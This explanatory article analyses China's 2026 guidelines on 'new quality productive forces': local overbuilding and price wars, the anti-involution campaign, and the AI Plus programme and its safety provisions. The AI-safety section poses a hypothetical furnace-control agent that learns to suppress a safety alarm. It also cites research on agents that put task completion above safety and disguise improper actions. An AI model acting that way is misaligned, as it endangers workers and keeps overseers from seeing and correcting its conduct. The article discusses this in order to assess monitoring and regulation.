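China is therefore right about why its electric cars are cheap, but its critics correctly explain why so many cars of all kinds are now going abroad. Tariffs do not solve the export problem. Europe's extra duties covered only fully electric cars, so Chinese companies shipped more hybrids. In 2026 Brussels and Beijing agreed to limit hybrids too, and companies are now expected to ship more before the limit begins. Richer Chinese households would buy more of the output, but apart from the incentives for green purchases, the 19 measures contain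 very little to raise consumer spending and nothing on pensions or health care. On 20 October the NDRC said only that it would introduce further policies to expand domestic demand as needed.

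## Why do the guidelines warn against bubbles?

Weak demand at home explains part of China's spare capacity, but it does not explain why so many provinces built the same kinds of factories. The closing part of the guidelines addresses this duplication. According to Xinhua's full text, officials must not abandon the real economy for speculation, draw up oversized plans that cover every industry, or create bubbles. They also must not let industry hollow out, leave a gap between old industries and new ones, or pursue novelty at the expense of everything else.

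The next sentence strictly forbids officials to misuse policy in the name of new quality productive forces, and it holds those who cause major losses by joining a rush or investing blindly accountable. The guidelines don't define a "major" loss or "blind" investment, and they don't name the body that decides. Because the penalty depends on a loss and not on duplication, it could encourage officials to keep failing projects open. A city with a failing battery plant can lend it more money, and nobody has to record a major loss as long as the plant stays open.

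In the interview that Beijing News published, the NDRC official told governments to stop "burning money" and competing ruinously for investors. The official described copycat plans and the neglect of older industries as early signs of trouble. That understates the problem, because some of the worst cases are older than Xi's phrase "new quality productive forces".

### Why provinces build the same factories

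Local leaders depend on their superiors for promotion, and those superiors compare them with leaders elsewhere. Growth and big projects are easy to compare. A leader often moves on within five years, which is enough time to open a factory, but if the factory fails, the leader has often left by then.

The tax system also favours factories. Value-added tax is China's largest tax, and the central and local governments split it equally. The local half goes mainly to the place where the producer is, not where the customers live, so a city gains more from making cars than from having residents who can afford them. A company may owe the tax even when it makes a loss, because it cannot deduct wages, although credits for new equipment reduce the bill at first.

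Local governments control urban land, and for decades they sold factory sites cheaply and made up the difference by charging more for housing land. After the property market collapsed, their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to less than 5 trillion in 2024. Many have turned instead to state funds that buy shares in companies. The city of Hefei encouraged this by making a large profit on the 7 billion yuan it invested in the struggling electric-car maker NIO in 2020.

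Other places have had worse results. A Xinhua commentary from June 2026 describes industrial projects, supposedly worth more than 10 billion yuan each, that stopped within two years of starting production. In another case, a local state-owned company bought a listed company from another province and then discovered huge hidden losses.

Beijing adds to the problem because when it names a favoured industry, 31 provincial governments start planning for it at the same time. In energy storage, for example, 26 provinces published targets for 2025 that may have been sensible individually but added up to more than double the national target, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025).

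An invented example shows how sensible decisions can together produce a glut. Suppose the country buys 100 machines a year and each plant can make 20. Each machine sells for 3 million yuan and uses 2 million yuan of materials. A plant's fixed costs, such as loan repayments and permanent staff, are 16 million yuan a year, so it must sell 16 machines a year, or 80 per cent of its capacity, to break even.

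| Plants | Average use of capacity | Each plant's yearly result | All plants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | +4 million yuan | +20 million yuan |
| 6 | 83% | +0.7 million | +4 million |
| 7 | 71% | −1.7 million | −12 million |
| 10 | 50% | −6 million | −60 million |

Five provinces can build plants and make a profit, and a sixth does no serious damage, but a seventh pushes them all into loss. If ten build, every plant loses money, even though each province had good reason to build if it expected only four or five others to.

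A governor who foresaw that all ten plants would be built might still build one. The plant would bring the province jobs and tax revenue that it would not otherwise get from the industry, and banks and outside investors would bear much of the 6 million yuan loss.

Price cuts then make the losses worse. Suppose one of the ten plants lowers its price by 100,000 yuan and wins two more orders. Before fixed costs, it earns 10.8 million yuan instead of 10 million. The other nine have to follow, and if total demand stays at 100 machines, every plant sells 10 again and earns only 9 million. This is a small example of involution, because each plant has acted reasonably and all are worse off. Closing may not help the owner either. A plant that still has to cover its fixed costs would lose 16 million yuan a year by closing and 7 million by staying open.

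### Chips, cars and robots

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC, which investors registered in 2017 to make some of China's most advanced chips. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan, but 112.3 billion of that never arrived, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021).

The people behind HSMC had no experience with chips, and one had only been to primary school, according to *Billion Dollar Heist*, Boyd's translation of an investigation by the Chinese technology site 36Kr. Their company held 90 per cent of HSMC but had paid in none of the 1.8 billion yuan it had promised. The government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, paid 200 million yuan for the other 10 per cent. It also supplied the later funding, which had reached 6.5 billion yuan by January 2019.

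Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, wanted a chip cluster to rival that of another district, which had backed Yangtze Memory, a successful maker of memory chips for smartphones. An investor told 36Kr that local governments see everyone else making chips and ask why they can't do the same, but never worry that their own project will overheat the market.

In December 2019 HSMC held a ceremony to welcome an advanced lithography machine from ASML. A month later it mortgaged the machine, still unused, for 580 million yuan. The builders had copied the plans of an old Taiwanese factory and made the ceiling too low for the machine. The district took over the company in November 2020, and the staff lost their jobs a few months later, before the factory had produced anything.

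HSMC was unusual in being a fraud, but it was part of a wider rush into chips. Boyd reports that 15 provinces and at least 29 cities secured chip projects in the first half of 2020. Two other projects, a $10 billion plant in Chengdu and a $3 billion one in Nanjing, collapsed that year.

Electric cars are a more difficult case than HSMC's factory, because many of the companies make good cars that people want, but the industry had too many plants. In May 2025 BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34 per cent, and several rivals followed. That summer the industry was using less than half of its capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today, even though the number of makers had started to fall the year before.

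Humanoid robots may be the next bubble. In November 2025, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao warned that more than 150 companies were making very similar robots and could crowd out real research, according to Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). An index of shares in humanoid robot companies had risen by nearly 30 per cent that year, although most factories and households were probably years away from using the robots. In the US-China Business Council's *Rewiring Incentives* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society discusses how China could avoid repeating in robotics what happened with solar panels and electric cars.

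The similarity of the robots is more worrying than the number of companies. Rival teams are useful when they try different designs, as with qubits, but competition among 150 teams building nearly the same robot mostly shows which of them can raise more money. The October guidelines promote robots in three separate measures, so a mayor who wants a robot factory can still cite them.

### The campaign against involution

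Party leaders began to criticise involution in 2024, and the criticism became a campaign in July 2025. That month the Party's top economic body promised to regulate how local governments attract investment, and the State Council promised to rein in "irrational competition" among electric-car makers. Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and the People's Daily put his question on the front page.

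A year later, the five-year plans of the 31 provinces mentioned artificial intelligence more than 1,400 times, or about 45 times per province, according to People's Daily's *China’s 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). The count shows that the rebuke did not make provinces more reluctant to mention AI. It is still consistent with the newspaper's finding that the provinces were following different paths, since a farming province may mention AI because it uses it to detect crop disease, not because it is building another data centre.

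The most visible part of the campaign concerns prices. In September 2026 the NDRC and the market regulator published a single method for deciding when a manufacturer's low prices are illegal dumping (Yu, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*, 2026). Later that month Shu Wei, a deputy head of the regulator, promised to investigate the costs and inspect the prices of companies that maliciously undercut others (Global Times, *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition*, 2026).

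Such rules depend heavily on which costs inspectors count. In the example, a plant at half capacity spends 2 million yuan per machine on materials, but 3.6 million once it includes its fixed costs. A price of 3 million therefore counts as dumping only if inspectors include fixed costs. If inspectors instead used the average cost of the whole industry, they would stop the best companies from undercutting the worst, which is how weak companies normally leave a market.

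Even a well-designed price rule would leave all ten plants in place. Measure 15 of the guidelines comes closer to addressing the cause by calling for better rules on who may enter a market and stronger action against monopolies and unfair competition. This fits the drive for a "unified national market", in which a province may not favour its own companies or keep out those from elsewhere. Since August 2024, governments have had to check new policies for tax breaks and subsidies that distort competition. But an office of the same government that wants the policy usually does the first check, which weakens the process.

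The two parts of the campaign can also conflict. The easiest way for companies to end a price war is to agree on output and prices, which monopoly law forbids. In January 2026 the market regulator warned makers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, against making such agreements. They had been trying to end a price war, as the government had told them to do.

None of these measures changes how the tax system rewards production or how superiors choose whom to promote. A governor who can no longer offer a subsidy will look for another incentive, such as an investment from a state fund or a cheap lease.

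### Have officials been punished?

The published cases are little evidence of whether the new clause will work. In June 2026 the Party's discipline commission publicised the cases of five officials who had pursued the wrong kind of achievement, Xinhua reported. The case closest to the subject of the guidelines is that of Long Yong, who led a district of Panzhihua, in Sichuan, between 2013 and 2021.

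Without research or expert advice, Long decided to develop industrial clusters for vanadium-titanium casting, new materials and rehabilitation equipment, and handed out large subsidies. Some production lines shut down as soon as they were finished because they broke national policy. Long also organised dozens of events to attract investors, who signed agreements worth several billion yuan, but less than 7 per cent of that money arrived.

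Another of the five brought heavily polluting chemical companies to a county in Jiangxi. The remaining cases involved a riverside park, a tourist attraction that involved demolishing homes, and a state company's sham coal trading. The Party expelled all five, and prosecutors took up their cases. But all five had also committed other serious offences, which the notice does not describe, so the bad investments alone might not have ended their careers. Long's decisions also came before Xi coined the phrase. A stronger test would be a case where an honest official loses a post for building a factory the country did not need.

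The clause also has a precedent. In October 2020, after HSMC failed, the NDRC announced that "whoever supports is responsible" for chip projects that caused major losses. The 2026 clause covers every industry and carries the Central Committee's authority, but the earlier warning did not stop provinces from rushing into other fields.

One reason is that officials can often hide a failure. An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*, an English version of the 36Kr investigation, said that it is hard to establish who is at fault when a chip project fails, and that local governments that discover fraud "absorb the losses, and stop talking about it". The article found no public account of what had happened to the billions spent on HSMC.

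A harsher rule could make this secrecy worse. It could also scare officials away from risky research, where honest failures are common, unless investigators judge a decision by what the official knew at the time. Investigators would then ask whether the official had checked the demand, the technology and the neighbours' plans. Long would fail this test, but an official who backed a careful fusion project would pass even if the project failed.

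### Have prices and factory use recovered?

Factory-gate prices fell for more than three years from late 2022, which is the main reason the leadership started the campaign. In November 2026 they were 5.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, though 0.3 per cent lower than in October, according to *国家统计局城市司首席统计师董莉娟解读2026年11月份CPI和PPI数据* (Dong, 2026), a commentary by a chief statistician at the statistics bureau.

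Industrial capacity utilisation has not recovered. It was 73.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, 1.5 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026).

| Industry | Capacity use, July–September 2026 | Factory-gate prices, November 2026, on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All industry | 73.1% | +5.3% |
| Cars | 66.2% | down by between 2.1% and 5.1% |
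| Electrical machinery, including solar panels and batteries | 72.9% | +5.9% |
| Computers and electronics | 80.2% | +5.4% |
| Chemicals | 69.7% | +17.5% |

Most of the price rise has little to do with the campaign. Eight industries, six of them in energy, metals and chemicals, added 5.56 points to the index. That is more than the whole increase, so prices in the rest of industry fell slightly on balance. A disrupted oil market and worldwide demand for AI hardware explain the rise better than price inspections do. Dong does credit capacity controls with improving the balance of supply and demand in some industries, such as non-metallic minerals, which include cement and glass and where prices rose for a third month in a row. But those factories were running at only 61.2 per cent of capacity, so the controls probably raised prices without removing the spare capacity.

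The best evidence that the campaign is working comes from solar panels and batteries. Caixin's *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低* (2026) reports that capacity utilisation in these industries had risen from its low point. Prices of electrical machinery have also risen, though higher metal prices must account for some of that. In car making, by contrast, capacity utilisation was the lowest in ten quarters, and car prices fell by another 0.6 per cent in November alone.

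Caixin also notes that the overall figure was the same as in the second quarter of 2016, during an earlier campaign to close surplus steel mills and coal mines. Many of these mills and mines belonged to the state, which could order them to shut. Most makers of solar panels and electric cars are private companies backed by local governments, so closing them takes more bargaining.

Some economists think the campaign has the wrong target. Li's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem*, an analysis from a Beijing business school, argues that the deeper problem is weak demand at home rather than too much production. The invented example supports this up to a point, because all ten plants would break even if demand rose from 100 machines to 160.

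However, extra demand would not rescue every industry. Sorensen, in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, also blames weak household spending, but cites an estimate that China is on course to make five to eight times as many solar panels as it is likely to need at home. That ratio overstates the glut, because Chinese factories supply most of the world, but no plausible rise in household incomes would make Chinese people buy that many panels. The argument that higher household spending would absorb the surplus is much stronger for cars, which richer households would buy.

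### Is overbuilding the price of success?

The 36Kr investigation of HSMC ends hopefully, pointing out that China's solar panel and electric car industries also went through subsidies, frauds and bankruptcies, and now lead the world. On this view, a bubble is an expensive but effective way to find good companies.

In the example, the five unnecessary plants cost the country 80 million yuan a year in fixed costs, or 240 million if the glut lasts three years. If the winners learn from competing to survive how to save 600,000 yuan of materials on every machine, they save 60 million yuan a year on 100 machines. The country then gets its money back in four years and gains from then on.

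This works only if the surplus plants close and if five competitors would not have found the same saving. The first condition is harder to meet in China, because local governments keep weak companies alive to protect jobs and tax revenue. If the glut in the example lasted ten years, it would cost 800 million yuan, and recovering that would take more than 13 years.

It is also easy to count the successes and overlook the failures, because visitors to Hefei hear about NIO, but cities rarely show visitors an empty chip factory. HSMC left behind little useful knowledge about making chips when it failed. Yangtze Memory succeeded in the same city as HSMC, which suggests that public money alone does not explain either result. In the 36Kr investigation, Song Chunyu, an investor at the computer maker Lenovo, proposed asking whether the founder is an industry veteran and whether the goals are realistic,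 and HSMC would have failed both tests before it received any money.

China Daily's *'Overcapacity' claim masks anxiety over China's green edge* (2026) is more defiant, attributing Western complaints to fear of China's growing strength in clean energy and advanced manufacturing. The argument has some merit, since the companies that survive a Chinese price war are formidable. But an industry can have both strong companies and wasteful overbuilding, and Xi and the NDRC have complained about duplication in much the same terms as foreign critics.

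Overbuilding has therefore probably helped China produce some of its winners, but mainly where the government eventually let the losers fail. The NDRC's plan for humanoid robots includes rules for entering and leaving the market. The rules on leaving are likely to matter more, because no official can tell in advance which of 150 companies will make the best robot.

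## Where does artificial intelligence fit in?

Measure 10 of the guidelines tells officials to fully carry out AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 programme for using AI throughout the economy and society. It names products through which China wants to spread AI, including connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and the humanoid robots that worry the NDRC. The measure also covers AI in older industries and the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and it ends with a sentence on safety. Measure 9 covers the digital economy that AI depends on, including rights over data.

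### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) applies AI to six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) are over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

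The document does not specify what its penetration targets are percentages of, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose people replace a quarter of their phones each year, and AI phones make up 40, 60 and then 80 per cent of sales over three years, starting from none. Penetration in the third year is 80 per cent if measured by sales, which meets the 2027 target, but only 45 per cent if measured by phones in use. Agents are even harder to count, because an agent may be an app feature that the phone's owner never uses. In June 2025, shortly before the State Council set the targets, about 36.5 per cent of China's population used generative AI.

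The October guidelines do not repeat these targets. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies set separate targets for factories around the turn of the year. Their *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses by 2027. The agents and models are supposed to inspect products by camera, schedule production and predict when machines will fail. The document also calls for training grounds and model production lines for humanoid robots, with factories among the robots' first users. The numerical targets are easier to check than a penetration rate, but an agent could count toward the 1,000 even if no factory finds it useful.

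### Why the NDRC expects use to drive progress

In the interview that Beijing News published, the NDRC official argued that China should use its large market, its complete range of industries and its many possible uses for AI to improve the technology. As AI improves, companies can use it for more tasks, which produces data to improve it further. For example, a camera system that checks car doors for scratches will miss some at first, but each missed scratch that a worker finds becomes training data. A factory that starts early should therefore have a better system two years later than one that waited.

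At a 3 November press conference reported by Yicai, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, described how this would work. The first projects will tackle dangerous, dirty or tiring jobs, such as mining, work at height and emergency rescue. For whole industries, the state is building "pilot bases" in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. A pilot base offers companies computing power, models and data for problems they share, and develops standards. A small foundry could then adapt a tested inspection system without hiring its own AI researchers. The NDRC will also publish guidance on where different kinds of AI are suitable.

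The argument is strongest for products that improve as they encounter unusual cases, such as self-driving cars. It is weaker for the most advanced general models, which take large numbers of chips to train regardless of how many factories would use them. In the DigiChina collection, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese government has steered companies towards present uses of AI and treats more general AI as something to explore over a longer period. If general models improve very quickly, some of the specialised systems that factories are now adopting could soon be obsolete. But a factory that has cleaned up its data and trained its staff would find it easier to switch to the newer models.

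### Computing power and data

The guidelines call for a national computing network. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina collection that the network is meant to pool computing power and send work to data centres with spare capacity. If data centres were busy 40 per cent of the time on average, raising that to 60 per cent would add as much computing as building 50 per cent more data centres.

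However, not all computing work can easily be moved between data centres. A company can train a model overnight in a distant province, but a robot on a production line may need a response within a fraction of a second. Programs written for Nvidia chips also need changes before they run well on Huawei's. The network can therefore distribute some computing power better, but it cannot make a thousand scattered data centres work as one large computer.

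Measure 9 covers data, the other main input. Suppose a type of machine tool breaks down once every five years. A factory with ten of them has about two breakdowns a year, too few to train a model that predicts failures. Five hundred such factories together have about 1,000. But sharing the records could reveal a factory's output to its rivals, and the factory, the toolmaker and the company that runs the software can all claim some right to them.

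Since 2022, China has separated the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products based on it. A factory could keep its records and let a software company use them without giving up control. The guidelines call for proper rules on these rights, on trading data and on sharing the proceeds, and measure 14 adds a national data market. The guidelines do not specify how to divide the money, so a factory has little reason to share its records until it knows what it will earn.

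### How widely do people use it?

Most of the official figures for 2026 concern the supply of AI. By the end of June, China had 2.8 times as much AI computing power as a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). The NDRC expects about 4 trillion yuan of new investment in the computing network by 2030, roughly as much as China spent on research in 2025. China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026) reported that the AI industry is growing by more than 30 per cent a year. None of these figures measures how many steelworks or hospitals use AI every day, because a data centre counts as computing power even when it is half idle.

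Driverless taxis give a better picture of actual use. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in the DigiChina collection that they had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones by March 2026, although American companies started experimenting years earlier. She credits Chinese regulators, who set aside zones for trials, approved pilot services and gradually wrote rules on liability, insurance and technical standards.

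Counting cities exaggerates how common driverless taxis are, since a city with ten of them counts as much as one with a thousand. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. That is a real business, but it accounts for far less than 1 per cent of China's ride-hailing trips. On this evidence, China has been quick to allow a new use of AI, but wide adoption will take longer.

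### The sentence on safety

Measure 10 ends with instructions for officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". The wording comes from Xi, who told the Politburo in April 2025 to build the same three systems for the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He had already used the three adjectives in 2018, at the Politburo's previous session on AI. The State Council included the three systems in its AI Plus document and also named hallucinations, algorithmic bias and models whose workings nobody can inspect as risks. NDRC officials repeated the formula in July 2026.

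The first half of Xi's sentence called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for using AI and ethical standards. The guidelines omit this half and keep only the three systems. The NDRC official included it when explaining measure 10, so it was probably cut for brevity, not because the policy had changed. Still, the sentence in the guidelines names the systems without mentioning the laws that would give anyone the power to run them.

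A hypothetical case shows what the systems would have to do. Suppose a dozen steel mills use the same AI agent to run their furnaces on less fuel. Operators raise the heat whenever a certain alarm sounds, so the agent learns to suppress the alarm. Such behaviour is plausible. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes Chinese research in which agents put finishing a task above safety and disguised improper actions as legitimate ones.

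| System | What has to happen in the steel mills | What the guidelines leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical monitoring | Someone notices in one mill's records that the alarm has stopped | Whether the mill, the software company or a regulator has to look |
| Risk warning | The other mills learn of the fault before an accident | Who has to tell them, and how soon |
| Emergency response | The mills turn off the agent and run the furnaces by hand | What triggers a shutdown, and who can order one |

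The closing part of the guidelines assigns "monitoring" to the Party's economic office and the NDRC, which means tracking the progress of the whole campaign, not the behavior of AI systems.

### Two kinds of control

English translations use "controllable" for two different Chinese terms. *Kekong* (可控), the word in the safety sentence, means that people can keep a system under control. *Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), literally "autonomously controllable", means that the technology is under Chinese control, so no foreign supplier can cut it off. The NDRC official used both in a single answer, asking for *zizhu kekong* hardware and basic software and then for AI that is *kekong*. Xi did the same in April 2025. The October guidelines use only *kekong*.

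A system can have either quality without the other. If the furnace agent runs on Huawei chips and Chinese software, its supply is secure, but it is still unsafe if nobody can stop it from suppressing alarms. An imported system with a well-tested off switch can be stopped, but its supply is not secure. A foreign reader could easily think a Chinese plan for "self-reliant and controllable" software is about safety when it is about suppliers.

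China backs the two aims with very different tools. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, reports in the DigiChina collection that the finance ministry proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 1 million yuan would count as 800,000, so a foreign one would have to cost less than that to win on price. Sun also reports subsidies that halve electricity costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. The guidelines offer no comparable reward for making a system easier to stop.

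The aims sometimes support each other, because Chinese engineers can repair a domestic system even if a foreign company refuses to help. They can also conflict, for example when the best safety software is foreign.

The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm, and Chinese regulators also apply it to political content. A chatbot that criticises the Party is unsafe in this sense, even if it never gives a dangerous answer about chemicals. A general claim of progress on *anquan* could therefore mean any of better censorship, better protection from hackers or better control of AI agents.

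### What would put the sentence into effect?

Measure 15 contains only a brief instruction to strengthen governance of AI, biology and other fields. It also calls for regulators to make fewer in-person visits and rely more on data. That suits software, which can report its own activity, but a regulator relying on data from the furnace agent would not learn about an alarm the agent had suppressed.

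China already has many binding rules that affect AI. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as well as rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media such as deepfakes. Companies must also register public generative AI services with regulators and label what their models generate. A regulation on AI companions took effect in July 2026. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement has become stricter this year, partly because of the labelling rules. But most of these rules cover what the public sees and how its data is handled, so they do little to regulate an AI agent used inside a steel mill.

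The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*. Its clause on AI commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but AI Safety in China notes that it adds no binding duties for companies.

Reporting rules are more definite. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious network incident within one hour, and most other operators within four. An incident counts as serious if it leaks personal data on more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. The steel mills' suppressed alarm would not meet either test until after an accident, too late for a report to serve as a warning. A non-binding guide from September 2025 grades emergencies in generative AI services by severity, but it does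 not cover industrial agents.

Standards come closest to covering such agents. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework showed growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework sorts risks into five levels by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. On that basis, the furnace agent would be a more serious risk in a dozen mills than in one. A third version came out in September 2026, and China's AI regulator warned about loss of control the same month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

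That is a change of emphasis from about a year earlier, when, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Some evidence supports the new concern. In its tests for early 2026, Concordia AI found that AI models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control was not. The framework is still voluntary, though, so a software company can ignore it unless a regulator or a customer requires it.

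Nobody can check whether an inspection system is "reliable" without an agreed way to count its errors. CGTN reported that in May 2026 the market regulator and the NDRC issued a guideline on measuring AI systems. The regulator described it as a shift from expanding computing power towards improving quality.

### Since October

Officials have announced more plans than rules since the guidelines came out. On 3 November Wang promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering AI systems from design to retirement. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI. In July the NDRC had promised to speed up the same law, and in March the justice minister had spoken of faster research on such legislation.

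The courts have moved faster. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an Opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who is liable when AI causes harm. If the AI is software, the victim must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. The more autonomous the software, the more care its developer and provider must take relative to the user. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. The Opinion gives software companies a reason to test agents before selling them, but the furnace agent's maker could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the fault.

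On 24 November the market regulator said China had led the creation of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *中, AI 국제표준 78건 제정 주도...생성형 AI 리스크 대응 지침도 마련* (2026) reports that China and several other countries also produced international guidance on risks in generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. International standards, like the domestic framework, bind a company only if a law or contract requires it to follow them.

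Wang also acknowledged on 3 November that several AI security incidents had occurred around the world in 2026, and said that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them. According to Sina Finance, Wang wanted countries to share reports of software vulnerabilities, warn each other of risks and coordinate their responses. These proposals roughly extend the guidelines' three systems to an international scale. China would be a more persuasive partner if it could name the office that other governments should contact.

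### A condition of growth or a brief clause?

Zhang offers the best argument for taking the safety sentence seriously. She argues that law is part of the infrastructure of Chinese innovation, because driverless taxis could not have left the laboratory without rules for testing and liability. The NDRC official made a similar case, calling development and safety two wings of one body. Madeline Carr goes further in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (2026), pointing out that China already has an extensive system of AI rules, assessments and government oversight, while American companies are still asking for one. The safety sentence may be short because that system already supplies the detail.

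Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the current five-year plan, compared with six in the previous one, and notes in the DigiChina collection that point after point calls on officials to "accelerate" AI's development and use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the regulator has not rushed out new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and has kept its influence by updating the voluntary framework. This supports a less generous reading, in which the document is about growth and mentions safety only briefly.

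Carr and Zhang are right about services the public uses, where regulators have powers and experience. The second reading fits better for AI inside industry, the main focus of measure 10. The guidelines support the spread of AI with pilot bases, a computing network and a data market, but their sentence on safety names no responsible office, deadline or penalty. Under the closing part, officials can lose their posts over a wasteful factory, but there is no equivalent clause for an unsafe AI system.

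The five-year plan's "trigger-based regulation" makes this gap more important. Zhang explains that regulators let a technology develop and step in when concrete risks appear. This is reasonable for a delivery robot that blocks a pavement, because people notice the harm and can easily correct it, but it works badly for an agent that hides its faults or spreads them to many factories within hours. Regulators could keep the light approach for most uses and still require companies to record what industrial agents do, report suppressed safety controls before anyone gets hurt, and test the off switch. A comprehensive AI law could impose these duties, but until one does, the furnace agent's safety depends largely on the steel mills and the company that sold it to them.
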